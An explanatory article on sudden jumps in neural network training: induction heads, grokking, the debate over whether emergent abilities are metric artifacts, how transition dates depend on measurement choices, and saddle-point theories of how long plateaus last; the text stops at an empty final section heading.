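# When Neural Networks Learn in Sudden Jumps: What Sets the Timing and Whether It Can Be Predicted

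## Sudden jumps during training

Neural networks learn most things gradually and some things abruptly. A network can train for thousands of steps with no visible progress on a task and then master it in far fewer. Researchers call this jump a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics. The period before it, when the network's error on the task barely falls, is called a plateau. Two examples have been standard since 2022. Language models learn to continue repeated patterns in their text within a short period early in training. Small networks trained on arithmetic tables can memorize the entries they are shown long before they can fill in the missing ones.

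### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the calculation does, and a language model has millions or billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good.

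The loss is a measure of the model's error. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*. After "I like my coffee with cream and", a model that gives "sugar" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that gives it one per cent has a loss of 4.6 nats. The loss curve that engineers watch during training shows the average loss over many thousands of tokens.

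Gradient descent lowers the loss by small corrections. For every weight, the training software computes a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

One such update is a training step, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move in it. Computing the slopes on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a small sample of examples, and the number of examples is called the batch size. Small batches reduce the computation per step but make its direction noisier. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep increasing its size. Adam, a very common variant of gradient descent,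 divides each weight's moves by the size of its recent slopes.

A seed is the random number that sets a run's initial weights and, usually, the order of its data. Training two runs that differ only in their seed is the closest the field comes to repeating an experiment. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers date a jump by testing successive checkpoints, so their precision is limited by the number of steps between checkpoints. For Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000, 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps up to 143,000. With these checkpoints, researchers can date an early jump quite closely, but a late one only to within 10,000 steps.

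Jumps are hard to see in the average loss because it combines everything a model is learning. A sudden drop in the loss for one skill can be hidden by slow changes in thousands of others. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to study training and not only the finished model, cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which smooth overall loss curves hid separate breakthroughs. These became visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of example.

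### Induction heads

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs process each token's vector separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic analyzed small transformers and described a head's work as two separable operations, selecting tokens and moving information from them.

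To select which tokens to take information from, the head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token so far. The dot product of the query and each key gives that token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The head then takes information from all those tokens, weighted by their shares, and adds it to the current token's vector. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large share.

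An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After tokens A B ... A, it attends back to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. The mechanism has two parts, in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it. At "sat", it writes into the vector that the preceding token was "cat".
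2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "cat". The query matches keys that carry the mark "preceded by cat", and the best match is "sat". The head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability.

If "sat" does come next, the same procedure then gives "on", and it continues this way through the sentence. The procedure works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues ran such heads on random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right position.

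A transformer with a single layer cannot do this. A head's score for "sat" depends only on the vectors of the current token and of "sat", and without an earlier head, the vector of "sat" contains nothing about the token before it. The induction head is therefore useless until a previous-token head exists. (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shows signs of another route, in which the earlier head passes on a token's position, but that also takes two heads.) The pair is among the best-understood circuits, or sets of components that together carry out one computation, in any language model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested this account in two-layer models by replacing each head's attention pattern with an idealized one. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction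 head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65%, and a rule that also matched longer patterns added another 10%.

His check appears as a comment on the study that made the circuit famous, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts later tokens because it has more text to go on, as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a visible bump, the only such bump in the run. None of this happened in the one-layer model.

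In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before and the new heads promoted that name instead.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues intervened in two ways. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and in those without MLPs nearly all in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context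 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar removal test in models larger than those small ones. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion stayed somewhat above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The study dates the jump quite well in the small models but less precisely in the large ones. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints over 10,000 steps and found the jump at 1 to 3 billion tokens. They point out that no scheduled change in the training settings explains it, though the learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, inside that window. For the large models, they saved a checkpoint only each time the step count doubled. Two neighbouring checkpoints fall at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so they could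 have missed a considerable difference in timing between models. They also trained each model only once, and every model trained on a given dataset received the same examples in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether the consistent timing is a general pattern or an accident of the random seed.

### Grokking

A stranger jump appeared in much smaller networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic tables. One task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 95 + 5 is 3 modulo 97. The network trained on a random part of the table's 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The rest formed the validation set, which tested whether the network could fill in sums it had never received. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

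Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, where the network trained on half of the table. (To the network, this is nearly the same problem as subtraction modulo 96, because renaming the symbols turns one into the other, except for the entries with zero.) Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until 100,000 steps, and it got nearly everything right only towards a million. The validation loss rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, which most engineers would take as a reason to stop training. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. The grokking delay is the number of steps in between.

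In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until, after around 10,000 passes through the training set, it climbed to nearly 100%.

The division curve rises more gradually than it appears to, because Power and colleagues drew it on a logarithmic axis, where the climb from 100,000 to a million steps takes up the same width as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. Measured in steps, the climb lasted longer than the wait before it. They also chose conditions to make the delay extreme, using Adam, no weight decay and ten times their usual number of steps. Most of their other experiments used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay that shrinks every weight by about 0.1% per step. Although the division run grokked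 without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their own set-up without regularization, the general term for weight decay and similar restraints.

Grokking was typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose together. On some tables, the networks never generalized in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they had only memorized their training examples after 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. While validation accuracy is flat, one cannot tell from that curve alone whether a run will grok later.

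The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in models other than neural networks, including linear regression.

### Steps, data and size

Both examples are jumps within one training run, so "when" has its ordinary sense. The emergence time is the training step, or the number of training tokens, at which a skill or concept first passes a stated criterion, such as 99% validation accuracy. Researchers also plot jumps against two other quantities, and "when" means something different in those plots.

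In a plot against the amount of data, each point is a separate run with a training set of a different size, so "when" a jump happens means how much data it took. Power and colleagues also made such plots, and the threshold in them depends on how long the experimenter keeps training. In one task, the network had to learn how permutations of five objects combine. When the training data made up 25 to 30% of the table of combinations, each percentage point less increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% made it five to eight times as long. A network that appears to have too little data may therefore only need more training steps. The two are harder to separate in Olsson's language models, which were never trained on the same text twice, so every additional step also added new data.

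On a plot against model size, each point is a finished model, so "when" a jump occurs means "at what size". Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, found that the ability to do arithmetic can change abruptly from one size to the next while the average loss falls smoothly. A jump between sizes does not imply a jump during the training of any one model.

Induction heads show how much a model's progress over training can differ from the effect of model size. In-context learning rises steeply as the model trains on more tokens. With increasing model size, it jumps between one layer and two, then hardly changes. Olsson and colleagues measured about 0.4 nats of in-context learning in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters.

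### What counts as a concept

People who ask when a network "acquires a concept" may mean a skill, a feature or a circuit. A skill shows in the network's behaviour, such as correct answers to new sums. A feature is information in the network's representations, which an observer can read off from its internal vectors. A circuit is the set of components that carries out the computation. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, pair each with its own measurement. For the skill, researchers measure loss on examples of the concept. For the feature, they train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal vectors as input, and record its accuracy. For the circuit, they remove a component and measure how much performance suffers.

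These measurements can give different dates. In modular addition, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the circuit that generalizes grows gradually during the plateau, while accuracy on unseen sums is still flat, so tracking the circuit gives an earlier date than tracking accuracy. In other cases the dates are close. Trott and a co-author studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The skill began to show around step 1,000, and in the smallest model certain attention heads began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the same time. Removing those heads reduced performance, but only at checkpoints where the skill had already appeared.

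Once an axis and a meaning of "concept" are chosen, two questions remain. The first is what determines when a jump happens. Training on less data delays grokking, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay induction heads, so the timing is not purely accidental. The second is whether the timing can be predicted from the early part of a run or from smaller models. Laboratories routinely predict a model's final average loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget. Biderman and colleagues call doing the same for capabilities the open challenge.

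## What counts as a phase transition, and how its moment is fixed

Researchers use "phase transition" in at least four senses, and an event can qualify in one but not another. The physicist's sense concerns how sharp a change becomes as a system grows without limit. The dynamical sense concerns how the weights move, and the statistical sense concerns which solution the data best support. The operational sense concerns the shape of a measured curve.

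### Four senses of the term

In physics, a phase is a range of conditions over which a material's properties change smoothly, and a phase transition separates two such ranges. Physicists detect a transition with an order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero on one side and clearly non-zero on the other. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and rises continuously from zero, with a kink, in a second-order one. Strictly, the jump or kink must be a true break in the curve (a non-analytic point), which appears only in the limit of infinite size. A finite system's curve is always smooth, however steep, so physicists test for a transition by measuring larger and larger systems and checking that the curve steepens.

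In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to find order parameters for neural networks too. For induction heads, the prefix-matching score is an obvious candidate. To measure it, researchers feed the model a random sequence twice and record the average attention a head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. The score is low before the jump and high after it. This meets the looser part of the physicist's definition, but the stricter part requires the jump to sharpen as the model grows. Olsson and colleagues saved too few checkpoints of their large models to measure how steep the jump was.

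Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's calculation treats grokking as a first-order transition in a two-layer network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarizes their model. The network's overall state has two competing minima, one for memorizing and one for generalizing, and it switches abruptly when the generalizing minimum becomes the more stable. (This account is second-hand, from authors at a high school and an electronics company.) A theory of this kind describes an idealized network in equilibrium, but Hong and Hong also cite a review by Bahri and colleagues which warns that real training is far from equilibrium, so the physics may be only an analogy.

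The dynamical sense concerns the path of the weights. A saddle point is a point on that path where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might have the loss ½(1 − ab)². The slope for a is −b(1 − ab), and the slope for b is −a(1 − ab). When both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and training stalls, even though the loss would fall if a and b grew together. From a start close to zero, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, and the pair grows exponentially. A quantity that starts at one millionth and doubles every 100 steps needs about 2,000 steps to reach one, and it stays below a tenth for the first 1,660. In a bifurcation, a related event, a resting point appears, vanishes or becomes unstable as some setting changes.

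Induction heads fit the saddle-point account well. Like a and b, the previous-token head and the induction head are of little use without each other. Two-layer models jumped sooner when Olsson and colleagues made the previous-token head unnecessary, as the account predicts. This result supports the account but doesn't prove it, because the timing alone doesn't show that the weights were near a saddle point.

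Grokking fits it less well. The training loss is already almost as low as it can go when the plateau begins, and in modular addition the generalizing circuit grows throughout the plateau. This looks more like a slow drift among weights that fit the training data about equally well than a stall at one point.

In the statistical sense, a transition occurs when the data begin to favour a different solution. Suppose a simple solution has an average loss of 0.50 per example and a complex one has 0.40, and add complexity penalties of 10 and 60. With n examples the totals, which statisticians call free energies, are 0.50n + 10 and 0.40n + 60. The simple solution has the lower total below 500 examples and the complex one has the lower total above 500, so their ranking flips at n = 500 even though neither solution changes.

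This may explain why grokking needs a minimum share of the table. It cannot explain when grokking happens, because the delay is measured in training steps while the amount of data stays fixed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested more directly whether the amount of data sets the timing for induction heads, by varying the batch size in small GPT-2-style models. With smaller batches, the heads formed after fewer tokens but more steps, so the number of tokens alone did not determine when they formed.

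In the operational sense, a phase transition occurs when a measured curve crosses a threshold or a statistical procedure detects a change point in it. Induction heads and grokking both meet this definition. It is the definition that gives the time of a transition directly from measurements, and studies of emergence time mostly rely on it. For Lubana and colleagues, a jump in one curve counts as emergence only if several tasks improve together and the model acquires, at that moment, a structure that helps with all of them. They treat grokking as a separate phenomenon because the models they study are rarely trained on the same example twice and so have no fixed training set to memorize first.

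### The argument that the metric makes the jump

A definition based on a curve depends on what the researcher plots. This became a point of dispute in research on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and described the change as a phase transition. For example, on a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters.

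Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that such jumps come mainly from the scoring. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Within a family of models, the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N. For illustration, let it follow a power law, L = (N/c)^α, with α negative.
2. The probability p of getting one token right is e^(−L), so it rises smoothly as well.
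3. The benchmark awards a point only if every token of the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of k tokens earns the point with probability p^k.
4. When k is large, p^k stays close to zero over most of the range of p and then climbs steeply.
5. A test with few questions cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero, so the smaller models look wholly incapable.

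It follows that the score can leap while the model itself improves gradually. The effect is large even for answers of ten tokens:

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Someone who tested the first model on 100 questions would find no correct answer about nine times out of ten.

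Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance instead of all-or-nothing accuracy, the jump became a gradual rise. Token edit distance counts the tokens one must change, add or delete to get the right answer. They then went back to accuracy but added test questions, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so with two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% raises the score from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues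 also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a suitably harsh score.

They admit that tokens are not independent, but their argument only needs the formula to hold roughly. A more serious difficulty is that the smooth scores may not measure the skill at all. Lubana and colleagues give the example of 10 + 11 = 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same edit distance, though one is off by 1 and the other by 10. A smooth rise in this score therefore doesn't necessarily show smooth progress at addition.

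*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar doubt about the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to smooth out the jumps of LaMDA, a Google model family. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts its full probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that gives every option a quarter scores 0.75 (lower is better). The second score is half the first, although both models ignore the question. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper compared models by their pre-training loss and concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), names tasks whose curves keep their breaks after a change of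 metric, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

The argument also explains little about the two standard jumps within a training run. Aoyama and colleagues followed four measures of induction: the prefix-matching score, the head's direct contribution to the right token, the right token's average rank among the 50,257 in the vocabulary, and accuracy. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, even though the first three give graded credit. In grokking, the answer is a single token, so the score doesn't involve raising per-token accuracy to a high power, which could distort the curve. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the validation loss also rose during the wait before the jump, rather than falling smoothly.

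Schaeffer and colleagues have weakened the case for inferring a sudden change inside a model from a jump in an all-or-nothing score, though they state that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. The jump may still be what matters to a user, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth underlying curve also doesn't make the jump easy to forecast. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and the model reaches 0.93, the success rate on ten-token answers is 48% instead of 35%. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

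### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

The opposite error is to miss a jump that is hidden in the average loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method of looking for such jumps without a predefined list of skills.

An obvious approach is to sort examples into groups whose losses fall at the same time. It fails when one token depends on several skills. In 347 + 285 = 632, the tens digit requires the model to add 4 and 8 and also to carry a 1 from the units. The method, POLCA, therefore divides each example's loss by direction of movement in weight space too:

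1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most, apart from the directions already collected. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how far the movement of the weights in that direction changed the example's loss. To a first approximation this is the slope in that direction times the distance moved. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. The running total gives one curve per example and direction.
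3. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have a similar shape. A token can then belong to different groups in different directions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on three-digit addition, where they knew which skills to expect, using a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters. Groups based on ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit (units, tens and so on) but not carrying. In the best of these groups, 51% of tokens involved a carry, close to the base rate of nearly half at any given position. In POLCA's best group, the figure was 97%. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, yet 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after that, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. When the directions were chosen at random, 90% of tokens in the best group still involved a carry, but only 3% of groups had late breakthroughs.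 The number of late breakthroughs found therefore depends heavily on which directions one examines.

POLCA breakthroughs are jumps in one component of the loss. The total loss on the same tokens often stays smooth, because movement in other directions can offset the change, so a POLCA breakthrough is weaker evidence of a sudden change in behaviour than the jump in induction. Kangaslahti and colleagues place the start of a breakthrough where the curve accelerates most, but for a falling loss, their printed formula gives the end of the drop instead.

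They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers had no answer key for these groups and refined the labels by hand. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations, both of which they acknowledge may require too many computing resources for large models.

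### How the criterion moves the date

Even when everyone agrees that a curve jumps, its date depends on the rule for reading it. Imagine a score that stays at zero until step 1,000, climbs in a straight line to 0.6 at step 2,000, and remains there:

- Fitting straight segments to the curve and taking the first knot, where one segment meets the next, gives step 1,000.
- Half of the run's own maximum gives step 1,500.
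- An absolute threshold of 0.5 gives step 1,833.
- The same threshold gives step 2,048 if the researcher saved checkpoints only at powers of two.
- An absolute threshold of 0.8 gives no date at all.

Aoyama and colleagues date the transition to the first knot, where the rise begins. Other researchers use the steepest point, which falls later, or a threshold. The choice matters most when comparing models. Under a relative threshold of one half, a model whose accuracy peaks at 20% counts as having acquired the skill at 10%, possibly long before a model that ends at 95% reaches half of its final accuracy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tried relative and absolute thresholds on 91 simple tasks and found that different models learn the tasks in a similar order only under the absolute one. The drawback of an absolute threshold is that accuracy on some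 tasks never reaches it. Liu and colleagues group those tasks together at the end of the order.

The choice of score can change the estimated time of a jump more than the choice of rule. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation for when induction heads form to each of their four measures. For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equations put the jump at roughly 2,900 steps by the prefix-matching score and roughly 9,200 by accuracy. Accuracy lags because it doesn't rise when the correct token moves from last place to second. For the much larger batches of the Pythia models, the same equations give about 410 steps by prefix matching and 450 by accuracy, so the lag between two measures in one set-up doesn't predict the lag in another.

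No rule can determine exactly when a transition happened between two checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues could not use the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints every 1,000 steps, because the first comes after 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably formed. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens. That is enough to order skills that emerge far apart, but not to separate events within the first few billion tokens.

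A logarithmic time axis can make gradual learning appear to have a plateau. Suppose accuracy follows 1 − e^(−t/10,000), where t is the training step. Accuracy rises fastest at the very first step and slows from then on, reaching 1% at step 100, 10% at step 1,000, 63% at step 10,000 and nearly 100% at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, these points form a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The steepest point also moves from step 0 on a linear axis to step 10,000 on a logarithmic one, whereas accuracy crosses 50% at about step 6,900 on both. Hong and Hong deliberately look for transitions on a linear axis, and report one in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare, where whole words replaced fragments with no visible mark in the loss.

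## Signal strength and starting weights: how long a plateau lasts

A plateau near a saddle point lasts until some very small quantity has grown large enough to change the network's output. The plateau's length therefore depends on how fast the quantity grows and how small it starts. One simple kind of network has an exact formula for this length, which generalizes the example of two weights, a and b, whose product had to reach one.

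### An exact timing law

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, train. Their basic network has two layers of weights, one from the inputs to the hidden units and one from the hidden units to the outputs. It cannot compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns very differently.

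Such a network learns correlations between input patterns and output patterns. For example, the inputs might be names of living things and the outputs their features. One correlation ties being an animal rather than a plant to features such as moving and eating, and another ties being a bird rather than a fish to having feathers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table of input-output correlations into separate pairs of patterns and gives each pair a strength, s. The animal–plant pair is stronger because it affects more items and more features.

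For each pair, let a be the weight that carries the input pattern into the hidden units, and b the weight that carries it on to the output pattern. The network has learned the correlation when the product u = ab reaches s. If the learning rate is small and a and b start out equal,

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ is one divided by the learning rate, and time counts passes through the training data. As in the earlier example, each weight grows in proportion to the other, so u creeps upward while both are small and then speeds up. Near s, the factor s − u slows it down, which gives an S-shaped curve. A single layer of weights has no such feedback. A lone weight w changes at the rate (s − w)/τ, which is fastest at the very first step, and it gets halfway in 0.69τ whatever the value of s.

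Solving the equation gives the time u takes to grow from u₀ to a later value u_f:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f))]

For half-learning, u_f is s/2 and the formula reduces to (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. Two correlations, one three times as strong as the other, then give these times:

| | s = 3 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-learning from u₀ = 0.001 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| Half-learning from u₀ = 0.0001 | 1.72τ | 4.61τ |
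| Rise from 10% to 90% learned | 0.73τ | 2.20τ |

Strength divides the whole expression, while the starting size appears only inside a logarithm. Making the starting size ten times smaller adds only 0.38τ to the time for the strong correlation and 1.15τ for the weak one. A twofold error in the strength therefore changes the estimated time by roughly a factor of two, but a tenfold error in the starting size changes it by only about a third when s = 1.

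The rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time whatever the starting size, so a smaller start lengthens only the wait before it. With s = 1 and a start of 0.001, u takes 2.35τ to reach 10%. That is hardly longer than the rise itself, so "phase transition" overstates how sudden the change is. With a start of one millionth, the wait is 5.8τ.

When a network learns both correlations, its loss drops twice, with a plateau between the drops. With a starting value of 0.001, the network has learned 98% of the strong correlation and 5% of the weak one at time 2τ. If the data had dozens of correlations with closely spaced strengths, the drops would overlap and the loss would look smooth.

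Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared more features. They simulated a linear and a nonlinear network, both starting from small random weights, and found the formula a reasonable approximation for both. The formula assumes that the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, and that the starting weights already line up with the correlations. When the weights start out random, the correlations compete for hidden units, which delays learning. They caution that the formula's agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

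A second experiment changed the starting weights directly. A five-layer linear network first learned to reproduce the images of handwritten digits it was given as input. This left it with much larger starting values of u for the next task, recognizing the digits. It learned that task faster than a network with small random starting weights, even counting the time spent on the first stage.

### What more layers do

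The mild dependence on starting size is special to two layers. With three layers, u is a product of three weights, and while they are small each one grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. For a correlation of strength 1, the equations of Saxe and colleagues give these times to half-learning:

| Starting size of each weight | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3τ | 9τ |
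| 0.01 | 4.6τ | 99τ |
| 0.001 | 6.9τ | 999τ |

In the three-layer network, starting with weights ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer and the jump abrupt. From weights of 0.01, the network takes about 98τ to reach 10% and then only 2τ more to reach 90%.

Saxe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that depth need not slow learning much. They trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input and output) on the digits, and learning times levelled off as depth increased. The findings don't conflict, because Saxe and colleagues fixed the starting product at 0.001, not the size of each weight. The 100-layer network has 99 layers of weights, so a product of 0.001 works out to an average factor of about 0.93 per layer, which isn't small.

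The arrangement of the starting weights matters as well as their size. When Saxe and colleagues used random weights scaled to preserve the size of a typical signal, learning times grew with depth. A product of many such matrices amplifies a few directions and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing, so most correlations start from a tiny u. Learning times no longer grew with depth when they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal.

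Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, an unreviewed preprint, extend the result to networks with smooth nonlinearities. They suppose that the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. The time to leave the first plateau then scales as follows:

- for r = 1, as 1/Γ;
- for r = 2, as (1/Γ) ln(1/ε);
- for r = 3 or more, as (1/Γ)(1/ε)^(r−2).

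Γ measures the overall correlation between the inputs and the target, and it takes the place of s. The total number of layers changes only the constant in front. The plateau in a ten-layer network with two small layers therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, as it does in a two-layer linear network. Rawal and DeWeese report close agreement with their experiments. The proof covers only the first escape, under idealized training with a vanishingly small learning rate.

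### A sequence of saddles

After escaping the first saddle, a network may reach another and plateau again. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why this happens in networks of several designs. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. They measure a network's size by its number of units, which are neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan an image) or attention heads.

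Their argument starts from the fact that a wide network can behave exactly like a narrower one. For example, a ten-unit network behaves like a one-unit network if nine of its units have zero weights. If the one-unit network has trained as far as it can, the slope of the loss is zero there and at the matching point of the ten-unit network. With ten units, however, some change to the weights can usually still lower the loss, so the point is a saddle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, a unit with zero weights stays at zero and two units with identical weights stay identical. A network that starts close to one of these arrangements can therefore follow the path of a smaller network, reach the smaller network's best solution, stall, and then start using another unit.

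According to the theory, training follows a path from solutions that need few units to solutions that need more. In simulations of six kinds of two-layer network, including convolutional and attention networks, the network first stalled at a solution that needs one unit and then moved on to one that needs two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on heuristic arguments to get from the existence of such a path to the claim that training follows it.

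The reason the jumps are separated in time depends on the network's design. In linear networks, they are separated because correlations in the data differ in strength. Suppose all weights start near 0.001 and the two strongest correlations have strengths 3 and 1. By the time the weights for the stronger one have grown a thousandfold, to about 1, those for the weaker one have grown tenfold, to 0.01, so the network has barely begun to learn the weaker correlation. If the strengths are 1 and 0.9 instead, the weights for the weaker one have already reached 0.5 by then, and the two jumps overlap.

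In simplified attention models, the heads jump at separate times because of their starting weights. A head's output depends on a product of three factors, so it grows faster than exponentially and a small initial lead widens. For example, if two equally useful heads start at sizes 0.011 and 0.010, the second is still at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. If the product had only two factors, growth would be exponential, and the second head would be at 0.91 by then, so the two would jump almost together.

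The number of outputs also affects what a network learns as it leaves the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese show that a network with a single output learns several features of the target together at that point, in proportions that the data fix in advance. This is consistent with the linear case, where a single output leaves only one input-output correlation to learn. For deep networks with ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers along the best route out of the first saddle.

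Some plateaus have causes other than small weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) summarizes work from the 1990s in which Saad and Solla analyzed small networks learning to imitate another network. They found a long plateau during which every hidden neuron resembled every neuron of the other network to the same degree. Slight initial differences between the hidden neurons grew exponentially until the neurons specialized, which ended the plateau. How much the starting weights differ between neurons therefore affects how long this kind of plateau lasts.

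### Predicting the times of successive jumps

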